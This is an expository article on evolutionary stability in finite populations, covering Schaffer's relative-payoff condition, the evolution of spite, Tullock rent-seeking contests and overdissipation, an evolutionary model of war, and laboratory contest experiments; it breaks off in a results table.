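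Strategies among people and firms often spread by imitation, which makes it less obvious whom a mutant has to beat. Ireland gives an example with two pairs of players. The mutant earns −1 and its opponent −10, while the other pair earn 2 each. The three non-mutants average −2, so the mutant invades by Schaffer's criterion. But the players in the other pair are making money, and Ireland doubts that they would copy someone who is going bankrupt. He proposes restricting the definition to mutants that earn at least zero. The problem doesn't arise for animals competing for a fixed number of places, because a rival's ruin frees a place whether or not anyone imitates the mutant. Schaffer applied the idea to firms a year later, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, but whom a mutant firm has to beat depends on how strategies spread.

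A stable strategy does not always exist. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) considers games with two players and finitely many actions, where stability requires that a player using the action never earns less than its opponent. Some action meets this requirement unless the game of relative payoffs is a generalized form of rock-paper-scissors, in which every action loses to some other.

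### Peace and harm

Schaffer's condition is easiest to see in a game with two actions. Two peaceful players earn 3 each. When a harmer meets a peaceful player, the harmer earns 2 and the peaceful player earns 0. Peace is a strict Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to harm against a peaceful rival earns 1 less. It is also an ESS by the standard definition.

Now put one harmer into a population of N. It meets only peaceful players and earns 2. A peaceful player meets the harmer once in every N − 1 encounters, so the residents average

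3 × (N − 2)/(N − 1).

The residents average 0 when N = 2 and 1.5 when N = 3, so in both cases the harmer does better and invades. When N = 4 they average 2 and tie with the harmer. When N = 5 they average 2.25 and the harmer falls behind. Hamilton's reasoning gives the same threshold. The harmer gives up 1 to destroy 3, which puts it ahead of the residents if 3 is more than N − 1.

The argument so far has involved a single harmer, which never meets another. Once there are several, what they do to each other also matters.

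### Several mutants at once

Schaffer treated resistance to one mutant as an equilibrium condition and added a separate stability condition for larger groups of mutants. In a population with M mutants, each mutant can meet M − 1 other mutants, and each resident can meet all M. Stability requires residents to earn more on average than mutants. A strategy is *globally stable* if this holds for any number of mutants.

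Suppose first that harm adds up, so that a harmer who meets another harmer loses 1 for its own act and 3 for the other's, and ends with a payoff of −1. A harmer's payoff minus a peaceful player's is then (4 − N)/(N − 1), however many harmers there are. Peace is therefore globally stable in populations larger than four, and harm is globally stable in smaller ones.

Suppose instead that two harmers partly block each other's attacks and earn 1 each. In a population of five, a single harmer still earns less than the peaceful residents, 2 against 2.25. But two harmers earn 1.75 each, while the three remaining residents earn 1.5. In a population of ten, it takes five harmers to earn more than the residents. A population can therefore meet Schaffer's first condition and still be vulnerable to a small group.

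The second condition matters in the hawk–dove game for a different reason. When ten residents play hawk with the stable probability of 0.625, a single mutant earns the same as they do, whatever it plays. Two mutants that always play hawk earn less than the residents (0 versus 0.03) because they sometimes meet each other. Schaffer proved that in games with two players and two actions, a stable mixed strategy is globally stable against any one type of mutant. Two different types arriving together can sometimes invade, and he also derived the condition under which they can.

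In a large class of games, the first condition implies the second. Leininger (2004) proved in *Fending Off One Means Fending Off All* that any strategy that resists one mutant is globally stable if the game is aggregative and submodular. In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on its own action and on a total of everyone's actions. Submodularity means, roughly, that the more the others do, the less a player gains by doing more. The lake game is submodular, and the result holds there even though only pairs meet. If residents work at the stable effort x, a single mutant working at y earns (y − x)² less than they do, and each additional mutant widens the gap by (y − x)²/(2(N − 1)) because deviant fishers get in each other's way. In teamwork, each additional mutant narrows the gap by the same amount but never closes it.

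Ties make it unsafe to treat even a very large population as infinite. Neill describes a game in which residents and mutants both earn 2 against residents, residents earn 0 against mutants, and mutants earn −1 against each other. The residents' strategy is an ESS by the standard definition. But in any finite population, however large, one or two mutants earn more than the residents, and three mutants earn the same as the residents. These few mutants are harmless until a second type of mutant arrives. If the two types do very well against each other, they can take over the population together. Neill therefore proposes a different test for large populations. When mutants and residents earn the same against residents, a resident must earn more from meeting a mutant than the mutant does, and at least as much as a mutant earns from meeting another mutant. Some strategies pass this test but fail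 the standard one, and others pass the standard one but fail this test.

### Chance and the strength of selection

Schaffer and Neill both assume that whichever strategy earns more will spread. But in a small population, a mutant that earns more can die out by chance, and one that earns less can take over. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues include chance in their definition of stability in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. At each step of their model, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Eventually the mutant's descendants either die out or take over. A mutant whose fitness is the same as everyone else's takes over with probability 1/N, since each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.

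Nowak and colleagues call a strategy stable in a population of N if it passes two tests. A single mutant must have lower fitness than the residents, which for pairwise games is the strict form of Schaffer's condition. The mutant's chance of taking over must also be below 1/N. When payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, the second test becomes

(N − 2)·w(y, y) + (2N − 1)·w(y, x) < (N + 1)·w(x, y) + (2N − 4)·w(x, x).

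If two harmers earn −1 each, peace passes both tests whenever N is above 4. If they earn 1 each, it passes the first test when N is above 4 but the second only when N is above 8. In populations of five, six or seven, selection therefore works against a lone harmer but still makes it more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. The harmer starts at a slight disadvantage, but chance births can produce enough harmers to give them the advantage. This takes one more harmer in a population of five and two more in a population of six or seven. If fitness equals payoff, a lone harmer takes over a population of five 28% of the time, compared with 20% for a neutral mutant.

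The strength of selection cancels out of the usual equations for infinite populations, but it matters a lot in finite ones. In a population of 100 playing the same game, with a payoff of 1 each when two harmers meet, harmers do better than peaceful players only once there are 50 of them. If fitness equals payoff, a lone harmer has less than one chance in a million of getting there and taking over. If payoffs barely affect fitness, its chance is only slightly below the neutral 1%. When selection is weak, the outcome depends mostly on drift, so "selection opposes the mutant" may describe a very small effect. Nowak and colleagues also found that when selection is weak, the population is large and each strategy is the best reply to itself, selection favours a takeover if the mutants need less than a third of the population to break even. The harmers here don't meet this condition, because they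 need half.

Taylor and colleagues used the same process to classify every game with two strategies. Infinite populations allow three general patterns: one strategy always wins, the two coexist, or whichever is common wins. Finite populations allow eight, because a strategy's prospects of invading and of taking over can differ. A single game can also pass through several patterns as the population size N grows. In one of their examples, strategy A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while strategy B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A earns more than B against either opponent, but selection favours B on every measure when N is 21 or less, because B earns 3 when the two meet and A earns only 1.02. A has the advantage on every measure only when N is at least 102.

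Harming others without changing one's own payoff remains advantageous in a finite population of any size. Taylor and colleagues consider a game in which a player receives 3 from a generous opponent and 1 from a mean one, so being mean does not change a player's own payoff. A lone mean player takes over a generous population with probability 3/(2N), and a lone generous player takes over a mean one with probability 1/(2N). The first probability is three times the second at every population size because, although the gap in fitness shrinks roughly as 1/N, a takeover needs more steps in a larger population, and the small advantages at each step multiply.

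The same pressure makes cooperation hard to start in very small populations. Nowak and colleagues studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 a round, mutual defection earns each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Some players always defect, while others cooperate at first and then copy their opponent's last move. Under weak selection in a large population, selection favors the copiers taking over if games last more than 3 rounds on average. The average must exceed 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three. In a population of two, no number of rounds is enough, because the copier loses the first round to its only rival.

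These fixation criteria are more complete than Schaffer's, but they require more assumptions. Molina and Earn (2021) point out that the probability of taking over depends on how fitness differences translate into births and deaths, so a strategy can be stable under one selection process and not under another. Schaffer's comparison requires only the payoffs, the population size and the number of individuals who meet.

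Patrick Forber and Rory Smead used simulations to separate the advantage of harm from the effect of chance. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* describes their 2014 model, in which prosocial individuals give every partner a benefit b, and spiteful ones pay a cost to withhold it. A partner who goes without gets 1. Selection favours spite when

b > cost × (N − 1) + 1,

which is Hamilton's condition again, since the harm done by withholding is b − 1. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, this is the peace and harm game in which two harmers get −1, with 1 added to every payoff. Forber and Smead saw a paradox here: the more valuable the help, the more damage a spiteful individual does by refusing it. With a cost of 0.1 and a population of 100, selection favours spite once the benefit exceeds 10.9.

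They then removed the finite-population effect by letting individuals interact with themselves, so that both types faced the same mix of partners. Selection now never favoured spite, but spite still evolved more often as the benefit rose, and its frequency approached one half. When the benefit is large, the fitness lost through spite is trivial relative to it, so drift determines the outcome. The fact that a population has become spiteful is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured spite.

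*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* adds a penalty when two spiteful individuals meet, because they might fight, for example. With a penalty of 1, a benefit of 26 and the same cost and population as before, spite has the advantage only while 16 or fewer individuals are spiteful. A single spiteful mutant can therefore invade, but selection stops spite from taking over, which is the reverse of what happens with the harmer in a population of five.

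All of these models hold N constant. In 2013 Smead and Forber let N vary and found that unconditional spite could evolve in any finite population, even a well-mixed one. Harm can also limit a population's growth, and harming others remains advantageous while the population stays small. In some versions of Smead and Forber's model, spite helps to maintain the conditions that favour it, whereas Hamilton had expected such small populations to die out before spite mattered much.

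## Contests: effort beyond the selfish level

In a contest for a fixed prize, a player can raise its chance of winning only by lowering everyone else's, so all effort harms rivals. In a small population, this harm benefits the player who causes it. The resulting effort exceeds the selfish level by an amount that depends on the size of the population, the number of contestants and how strongly effort affects who wins.

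The standard model of contests comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. He studied *rent-seeking*, or spending on lobbying and similar activities to win a privilege such as a monopoly. According to Gu and colleagues, Richard Posner proposed in 1975 that competition for a monopoly uses up its whole value. In Tullock's 1980 model, selfish players usually spend less than that. Economists have since applied the model to research races, promotions, lawsuits and wars.

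### The Tullock contest and selfish effort

Suppose n players compete for a prize worth V, and each pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. If one player's effort is x and each of its rivals' is y, its chance of winning is

xʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ),

and its expected payoff is this chance times V, minus x. If the players split the prize in proportion to these chances instead of drawing a winner, the expected payoffs are the same.

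The number r measures how strongly effort affects the result. When r = 1, a player who spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely as the rival to win, as if both were buying lottery tickets. When r = 2, the same player is four times as likely to win. As r grows without limit, the contest turns into an auction in which the highest bidder always wins and every bidder pays their own bid.

A selfish player raises its effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings:

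r(n − 1)xʳ⁻¹yʳV / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ)² = 1.

In equilibrium all players choose the same effort. Putting y = x reduces the left-hand side to (n − 1)rV/(n²x), so the Nash effort is

x = (n − 1)rV/n².

With four players, a prize of 100 and r = 1, each player spends 18.75. Together they spend 75, and each has an expected payoff of 25 − 18.75 = 6.25.

### The stable effort in a finite population

Now suppose that the contestants come from a population of N and that one mutant spends slightly more than the rest. If this raises its expected winnings by s, its rivals' winnings fall by s in total, because there is only one prize. Under Schaffer's condition, a unit of loss to any rival is worth 1/(N − 1) to the mutant, so the extra effort is worth

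s + s/(N − 1) = s × N/(N − 1).

The mutant's best effort is therefore the one that a selfish player would choose if the prize were N/(N − 1) times as large. Since Nash effort is proportional to the prize, the stable effort is

x = N/(N − 1) × (n − 1)rV/n².

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) worked out the stable effort for Tullock's model in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*. Leininger (2003) showed in *On evolutionarily stable behavior in contests* that stable behaviour in a contest always differs from Nash equilibrium. This is because whatever one contestant gains in winnings, the others lose, so the term s/(N − 1) in the derivation is never zero when N is finite.

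For contests between four players with a prize of 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Population | Effort of each player | Total effort | Payoff of each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 21.4 | 85.7 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 19.2 | 76.9 | 5.8 |
| Infinite | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |

Selfish effort is unstable in small populations. If one mutant player spends 25 while its three opponents stay at the selfish level of 18.75, its payoff falls from 6.25 to 5.77, a loss of 0.48. Each opponent's payoff falls from 6.25 to 4.33, and their combined loss of 5.77 is twelve times the mutant's. By Hamilton's condition, a mutant spreads in a population of size N if the harm it does exceeds N − 1 times its own loss, so this one spreads in any population smaller than 13. It dies out in a population of 40, although a mutant that raised its effort by less could still invade.

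### Spending more than the prize is worth

When the whole population meets in one contest (N = n), the stable effort is rV/n each, so total effort is rV regardless of the number of contestants. Selfish players spend (n − 1)rV/n in total, which increases with n. With r = 1, two selfish players together spend half the value of the prize and a hundred spend 99% of it, while the stable total is 100% in both cases. The excess over selfish behaviour is therefore largest when there are few contestants.

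*Dissipation* is economists' term for total effort as a fraction of the prize. If r is greater than 1, stable total effort exceeds the prize, which is *overdissipation*. *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking* (2001), the first version of the paper by Hehenkamp and colleagues, called this result an "overdissipation law".

In a contest with four players, a prize of 100 and r = 1.2, each player spends 30 at the stable effort and wins 25 on average, so each loses 5. A selfish player would drop out and earn 0. The other three would then share the prize and earn 33.3 − 30 = 3.3 each on average. Dropping out raises the player's payoff by 5 but each rival's by 8.3, so the player ends up behind its rivals.

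The same reasoning shows how large r can be before the stable effort stops being stable. Sano (2006), in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*, considers a mutant that spends nothing. Its rivals have spent rV/n each and receive V/(n − 1) each, so they stay level with it or ahead only if

r ≤ n/(n − 1).

This is also the condition for the Nash effort above to be an equilibrium, because a selfish player would drop out if its payoff were negative. The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten, so the stable total can reach twice the value of the prize with two contestants but at most 1.11 times its value with ten.

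Overdissipation is harder to reach when the population is larger than the contest. With four contestants from a population of eight, r must be above 1.17. With four from a population of 40, it must be between 1.3 and the upper limit of 1.33.

Above the limit, no single level of effort is stable, but players can randomize. In the auction where the highest bidder wins and everybody pays their bid, two selfish bidders choose at random between 0 and the value of the prize. Together they spend exactly that value on average, though they sometimes spend more in a particular auction. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, found that in the stable version both bidders choose at random between 0 and twice the value of the prize. Together they spend twice the prize's value on average, and half of all bids are higher than the prize itself.

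Overdissipation also depends on losers paying. Shunda (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Behavior in Winner-Pay Contests*, studied contests in which only the winner pays its bid. Stable bids were still above Nash bids, but spending never exceeded the value of the prize.

### Whether anyone would copy a losing bid

If everyone loses money in an equilibrium, some process must keep them in it. Hehenkamp and colleagues had imitation in mind, and Sano modeled it explicitly. In each period, some players copy the effort of whoever earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally someone tries an effort at random. In the long run, everyone spends rV/N almost all the time, as Schaffer's condition implies. This happens because a single player who tries rV/N earns at least as much as the others, whatever common effort they had settled on, so they copy it.

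Sano's process leads to this outcome for every r up to N, well beyond the limit for Schaffer's stable effort. With four players and r = 2, each ends up spending 50 for a quarter of a prize worth 100. Sano found this implausible because even a player with little information knows that bidding nothing avoids a loss, and so has little reason to copy the most successful bid if it lost money.

Sano therefore changed the rule so that players copy the best bid only if it at least broke even, and otherwise spend nothing. If r is 1 or less, the outcome stays the same. If r is above 1, overdissipation disappears, and in the long run either everyone spends V/N, so total spending equals the prize, or nobody spends anything. He expected the first outcome to be more common, because someone is likely to bid when a prize is unclaimed, though a high entry fee could discourage this.

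Sano's objection, like Ireland's objection to Schaffer's definition, applies only where strategies spread by imitation. It does not apply to an organization that dismisses its lowest performer every year, because those who drop out of the contest with r = 1.2 would be dismissed first, however sensible their choice. The stable effort of V/n at r = 1 is less vulnerable to the objection, since nobody loses money there.

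### Prizes paid for by the losers

Leininger objected in 2019 that "overdissipation" measures spending against the wrong prize. In some contests, which economists call *transfer contests*, the losers pay for what the winner receives. A tariff, for example, transfers income from one group to another, and the group that loses the political fight pays whether or not it lobbied.

Suppose the winner receives V and each of the n − 1 losers pays an equal share of it. The difference between winning and losing is then

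V + V/(n − 1) = nV/(n − 1).

A selfish player in a transfer contest for V therefore behaves like a selfish player in an ordinary contest for nV/(n − 1). This is also the stable behaviour in an ordinary contest for V when N = n. With four players and a prize of 100, the difference between winning and losing in the transfer contest is 133.3. Since r cannot exceed 1.33, the stable total effort cannot exceed 133.3, so there is never overdissipation relative to this larger prize.

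Leininger argues that the larger value is the right one in nature. Resources there are limited and do not arrive from outside, so whatever one animal takes is no longer available to the others. He concludes that the long debate about overdissipation was "somewhat contrived".

The equivalence gives the stable effort directly from any known Nash solution, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about waste. If the winner's gain equals the losers' payments, the transfers add up to zero, and the group loses everything it spends on effort. Four players who spend 120 in a transfer contest for 100 are 120 worse off in total, whereas in an ordinary contest they would have received the 100. Revaluing the prize explains why individuals are willing to spend so much, but the spending is just as wasteful. Also, many human prizes, such as a grant from an outside foundation, come from outside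 the group of contestants.

A selfish player who overestimated the prize by a factor of N/(N − 1) would also make the stable effort. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) find that players who overestimate how much their own effort affects the result can together spend more than the prize is worth. Effort rises with overconfidence at first, but falls once overconfidence is high relative to the number of players. Spending more than the prize is worth is therefore not enough to show that contestants want to harm each other.

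### An effort that never falls below the average

Schaffer's condition compares one mutant with residents who all behave alike, but rivals in real contests may choose any effort. When r = 1 and the whole population competes at once, a player who chooses the stable effort V/n never earns less than the average of its rivals, whatever they spend. This property is much stronger than Schaffer's condition. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, call V/n "unbeatable on average" and prove that no other effort has this property. They credit Alex Possajennikov with first suggesting it in 2024.

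The proof takes a few lines. Let T be the total effort of all players and m the average effort of the rivals. With r = 1, each unit of effort wins V/T of the prize and costs 1, so every player earns V/T − 1 per unit. The player who spends V/n therefore earns

(V/n) × (V/T − 1),

and its rivals earn, on average,

m × (V/T − 1).

The difference is (V/n − m) × (V − T)/T. Since T = V/n + (n − 1)m, we can replace V − T with (n − 1)(V/n − m), which gives

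(n − 1) × (V/n − m)²/T.

A square is never negative, so the difference is zero if the rivals also average V/n and positive otherwise.

When the rivals spend little, total spending is less than the prize, so each unit of effort makes a profit, and our player earns more than the rivals' average because it spends more. When the rivals spend a lot, each unit makes a loss, and our player loses less than their average because it spends less. Suppose four players compete for a prize of 100 and our player spends 25. If the rivals spend 10 on average, our player earns 20.5 and they earn an average of 8.2. If they spend 40 on average, our player loses 7.8 and they lose an average of 12.4.

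No other effort works against rivals who all spend V/n, because a player who spends a different amount earns less than they do. For example, a selfish player facing three rivals who each spend 25 does best by spending 11.6. It earns 1.8, more than the 0 it would get by matching them, but its lower spending raises each rival's payoff to 3.9.

The guarantee is only about the rivals' average payoff. If the rivals spend 10, 10 and 40, the player at 25 earns 4.4, which is more than their average of 3.5 but less than the 7.1 earned by the highest spender. The player can still make a loss, as in the contest against rivals who spend 40 on average. If chance decides who gets the whole prize, the guarantee applies only to expected payoffs.

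Even so, when players share the prize in proportion to effort, a player whose effort is V/n can never have the single lowest payoff. If the lowest earner has to leave, that player is safe whatever the others do, unless everyone earns the same. Duffy and colleagues built an experiment around this elimination rule. They also note that the property holds in contests with r below 1 and in two-player contests with r up to 2.

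### Uncertain and costly entry

A job applicant often doesn't know how many others are on the shortlist, and a lobbyist may not know who else is lobbying. Gu and colleagues modelled this by letting each of n potential contestants take part with probability p. The stable effort for those who take part is still n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort, whatever the value of p.

Uncertainty about who takes part changes the level of both. With five potential contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 1, the stable effort is 20 if everyone is sure to take part and about 25 if each takes part with probability p = 0.5. Effort is higher in the second case because each participant expects fewer opponents, so its effort has more effect on the result. If p is very low, each participant's effort falls again because there may be no opponent. Expected total effort always rises with p, since more people take part. It exceeds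 the prize only if r is above 1 and p is high enough.

Gu and colleagues then let players choose whether to enter at a fixed cost. Selection can then act on the decision to enter as well as on effort, and it makes players more willing to enter. With three potential contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 1, selfish players all enter only if the cost is at most 11.1, while players in the stable population all enter at any cost up to 16.7.

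Suppose the cost is 15. Each player in the stable population pays it and spends another 33.3 on effort, so the three spend 145 in total on a prize of 100, and each loses 15 on average. If one of them stayed out, it would avoid that loss, but its two rivals would gain 16.7 each. Selfish players facing the same cost would sometimes stay out and break even on average.

When entry costs count as spending, overdissipation no longer requires r to be above 1. Gu and colleagues show that it occurs for some range of entry costs at every value of r they consider. With three potential contestants, r = 0.75 and a prize of 100, the range runs from 8.3 to 60.7. Above that range, too few players enter for overdissipation to occur. This result makes overdissipation much less of a special case. Sano's objection applies here too, however, because people who lose money by entering could notice that those who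 stay out do not.

Their formulas also imply that total spending never exceeds nV/(n − 1), or 150 in these examples. This is the same limit Leininger found for contests without entry costs.

### Why peaceful division becomes harder

So far the players have had no way to avoid the contest, but rivals can often divide the prize and avoid the effort of fighting. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) asked which divisions rivals would accept. In their model, two players from a population of N meet, and each learns what share it would get in peace. They cannot bargain over the shares. Turning down a share makes a fight more likely, and the fight is a Tullock contest with r = 1.

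Take two players of equal strength and a prize of 1. If they are selfish, each spends 1/4 in a fight and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A selfish player therefore accepts any share above 1/4.

In a population of N, the stable effort in a fight is N/(4(N − 1)), which leaves each player with

F = 1/2 − N/(4(N − 1)) = (N − 2)/(4(N − 1)).

This is less than selfish players get from a fight, so we might expect the players to accept smaller shares. But selection also counts what the rival gets. A player who accepts a share a leaves its rival with 1 − a, so peace is worth a − (1 − a)/(N − 1), and fighting is worth F − F/(N − 1). Setting the two equal gives the smallest acceptable share:

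a = N/(4(N − 1)).

| Population | Payoff from a fight | Smallest share accepted | Shares that both players accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 only |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3/8 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 1/3 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.278 to 0.722 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

(Konrad and Morath pair everyone, so their population is always even. The figures for three players assume that one sits out.) Rational players who put a weight of α = −1/(N − 1) on the rival's payoff would have the same thresholds, because they would value peace and fighting the same way.

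In a population of four, suppose a player can have 30 out of 100 in peace. If it fights, it expects only 16.7, a loss of 13.3. Its rival's expected share falls from 70 to 16.7, a loss of 53.3, which is four times the player's own. Fighting is advantageous when the rival loses more than N − 1 = 3 times as much as the player, so the player fights. In a population of two, it would fight rather than accept even 49, although it expects to get nothing from the fight.

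Konrad and Morath also allow one side to be stronger. Let b be a player's strength and 1 − b its rival's, so that b is also the player's chance of winning when both make the same effort. A selfish player then accepts any share above b², while the stable threshold is

b × (1 + (N − 2)b)/(N − 1).

If one player is twice as strong as the other (b = 2/3) and the population is four, the selfish thresholds are 0.44 for the stronger player and 0.11 for the weaker, so both would accept an equal split. The stable thresholds are 0.52 and 0.19, so the stronger player rejects an equal split and fights. In a population of two, each player insists on a share equal to its chance of winning, so only one division avoids a fight.

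Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a balance of power makes war more or less likely. In this model, a division causes fights when it doesn't match the two sides' relative strength, and the match has to be closer in a small population. Unequal strength does not in itself cause fights, because some division that gives the stronger side more is always acceptable to both.

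A peaceful division always exists, which also limits how much of war the model can explain. Two equally strong players who could choose their own division would split the prize in half and never fight. War in the model therefore requires something that fixes the shares, such as a territory that comes in two unequal pieces. Konrad and Morath present their result as a supplement to other explanations of war, such as uncertainty about the enemy's strength, which they leave out. The 2015 version of *Evolutionary determinants of war* adds that a population that accepts every offer can also be stable if a fight happens only when both sides want it.

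Applying the model to states requires something like selection among governments. Konrad and Morath suggested in 2013 that governments copy others that have done better. In 2015 they described a process in which successful governments keep their decision rules, while unsuccessful ones lose power or try new rules. They gave the Italian city-states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries as a possible example of a conflict among a few players in a small area. Neither version tests the model on historical data.

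*Evolutionary determinants of war* cites two laboratory studies in which people chose to fight at their own expense. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) offered an equal split to pairs in which one player was stronger, with b = 0.6 in one treatment. The stronger players often rejected it, even when this considerably lowered their expected payoff. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath, some players with equal strength rejected a share of 0.3, although a fight reduced the expected payoff of both players to about 0.12.

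The formula fits the second experiment more easily than the first. A player of equal strength should reject 0.3 in any population smaller than six. But a player with b = 0.6 should reject an equal split only in a population of two, because the threshold falls to 0.48 in a population of three. The stronger players in the first experiment therefore either behaved as if only their opponent mattered or had some other reason to fight. A dislike of unequal shares could explain why people rejected 0.3, but not why they rejected an equal split.

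## Laboratory contests with and without selection

Economists have run Tullock contests in the laboratory since 1989, mostly with students who play for money. The usual design doesn't reward a player for finishing ahead of the others, so players who care only about money should spend the Nash effort. Most spend considerably more. Duffy and colleagues repeatedly removed the lowest earner from such a contest. In theory, this should push selfish players to spend more than the Nash effort, but in the experiment it made spending fall.

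### The record of overspending

In the first of these experiments, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of students compete for $8. The Nash effort was $2, and the students spent $2.24 on average. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies, 28 of which found significant overspending. In the median study, participants spent 72% more than the Nash effort, and in several studies they lost money on average.

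When players spend 72% more than the Nash effort, whether their total spending exceeds the prize depends on the number of players. Two selfish players together spend half the prize, so a 72% excess raises their total to 86% of it. Four spend three quarters, and the same excess raises their total to 129%. Duffy and colleagues calculate that total spending in Sheremeta's sample was on average about 15.5% more than the prize.

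That seems fairly close to the stable effort, at which total spending equals the prize if the whole population meets in one contest. But the average hides a strong trend. Sheremeta lists 39 treatments, which give the following totals as percentages of the prize:

| Players | Treatments | Nash total | Stable total | Average actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 50 | 100 | 77 |
| 3 | 5 | 67 | 100 | 110 |
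| 4 | 13 | 75 | 100 | 133 |
| 5, 9 or 10 | 3 | 80 to 90 | 100 | 281 |

The stable total is the same for any number of players, but actual total spending rises with the number of players, from well below the prize to almost three times its value. Many experimenters also reshuffled the groups after every round, which makes the population larger than the contest and lowers the stable total. A concern for relative payoff therefore can't explain all the results, because it predicts too much spending in pairs and too little in large groups.

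### Joy of winning, mistakes or spite

A player who enjoys winning can behave exactly like one who wants the rival to lose. Suppose two players compete for a prize V, and each gets an extra pleasure worth J from winning and puts a weight α on the other's payoff. Winning instead of losing is then worth V + J − αV, so each spends

(V + J − αV)/4.

With a prize of 100, a spiteful player (α = −1/2, J = 0) and a player who values winning itself (α = 0, J = 50) both spend 37.5. If the prize is worth nothing, the spiteful player spends nothing, because winning would not cost the rival anything, but the player who enjoys winning still spends 12.5.

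In a 2010 experiment by Sheremeta, groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 120 and then once for a prize of zero. More than 40% of the participants spent money on the contest for zero, and they tended to be the ones who had spent more on the real prize (correlation 0.31). This is evidence for joy of winning, though Sheremeta acknowledges that some people may have bid because the experimenter asked them to, or because they make mistakes in any contest.

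*Money Isn't Everything* (2024) estimates the value of winning *Cutthroat Kitchen*, a television cooking show in which contestants bid for the right to sabotage their rivals. The most conservative estimate of the average prestige of winning a typical episode is nearly $10,000. Contestants who enjoyed ruining a rival's dish would also bid too much, so the overbidding alone doesn't show whether the motive is prestige or spite.

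Mistakes explain some results that neither motive explains. In a 2011 experiment, Sheremeta varied how much people could spend. Four players competed for a prize of 120, with a Nash effort of 22.5 and a stable effort of 30 if the four players are the whole population. When participants had 60 to spend, they spent 29.3 on average, close to the stable effort. When they had only 40, they spent 21.0, although they could still have afforded 30. People choosing at random would average 30 in the first case and 20 in the second. Sheremeta notes that a larger budget may also make people more willing to spend, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of mistakes.

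Participants who chose at random would also produce the trend in the table, because their spending wouldn't depend on the number of rivals. Lim, Matros and Turocy ran contests for a prize of 1,000 with two, four and nine players. The Nash effort fell from 250 to 99, but participants spent 325, 302 and 326. They seem to have hardly adjusted their spending to the number of rivals.

Across the 30 studies, overspending rises with the size of the budget relative to the prize. Sheremeta fitted a straight line to this relationship. Chowdhury and Moffatt reanalysed the data in a comment because other shapes are plausible. A model of random mistakes predicts that the effect levels off as budgets grow, and in one experiment spending eventually fell. Price and Sheremeta found that people who had earned their budget spent less than people who had been given it.

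Mistakes in these contests lower a player's expected payoff only slightly. If four players compete for 100 and one doubles the Nash effort from 18.75 to 37.5, that player's expected payoff falls only from 6.25 to 2.5. When a lottery decides who gets the prize, a difference that small is hard to notice. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy found that spending moved closer to the Nash effort when the players shared the prize in proportion to effort. Sharing makes the contest easier to understand, but it may also reduce the joy of winning because nobody wins outright.

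Wrong guesses about rivals alone can't explain the overspending. A selfish player never gains by spending more than a quarter of the prize, whatever they expect the others to do. Average spending was above that share in 11 of the 13 four-player treatments.

The best evidence for spite comes from measuring it outside the contest. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter asked people to choose between ways of dividing money with someone else, and then had them compete at a task. According to Sheremeta, spiteful participants worked significantly harder, but so did those who disliked inequality. *The appearance of homo rivalis* (Herrmann and Orzen, 2008) also combined contests with a study of social preferences, and showed that a concern for fairness could in theory produce overspending. Its participants competed in pairs for a prize of 16 and spent 8.20 on average. Two players with α = −1 would each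 spend 8, as would two selfish players who valued winning itself at 16 on top of the prize.

*Facing Your Opponents* (Mago, Samak and Sheremeta, 2016) found that people spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents. A photograph doesn't make it easier to work out how much to spend, so this result suggests that attitudes towards opponents matter. The paper's model includes both joy of winning and relative payoff. In an earlier version of the study, 51% of participants placed a positive value on winning and 67% behaved as if they wanted to be ahead of the others. The 67% figure is based on behaviour in the contest itself, so it is weaker evidence of spite than a separate measurement would be.

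These explanations are compatible, and several probably operate at once. Sheremeta left open which matters most. The evidence does not justify treating all spending above the Nash effort as a measure of spite.

### Removing the lowest earner

Duffy and colleagues ran 24 online sessions with 14 students each, or 336 in total. Four students at a time competed for 100 lab dollars while the others waited to enter. Each competitor got a new budget of 100 every round, kept whatever they didn't invest, and received a share of the prize in proportion to their investment. After each round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the four.

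In half of the sessions, the student with the lowest payoff in that round left. In the other half, the computer chose one of the four at random to leave. The students knew which rule applied. Each session had ten replacements, and the eleventh draw ended it. To keep the comparison fair, both treatments used the same twelve sequences of cycle lengths, where a cycle is the rounds between replacements.

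After each round, the students saw their own investment and payoff and the averages for the others. An on-screen calculator showed what any investment would earn against a guess about the others' average investment. Newcomers received no information about earlier rounds.

The Nash effort in this contest is 18.75 and the stable effort is 25. The results were:

| | Lowest earner leaves | Random player leaves |
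|---|---|---|
| Mean investment, all cycles | 25.43 | 27.50 |
| Mean investment, cycles 4–11 | 25.00 | 27.70 |
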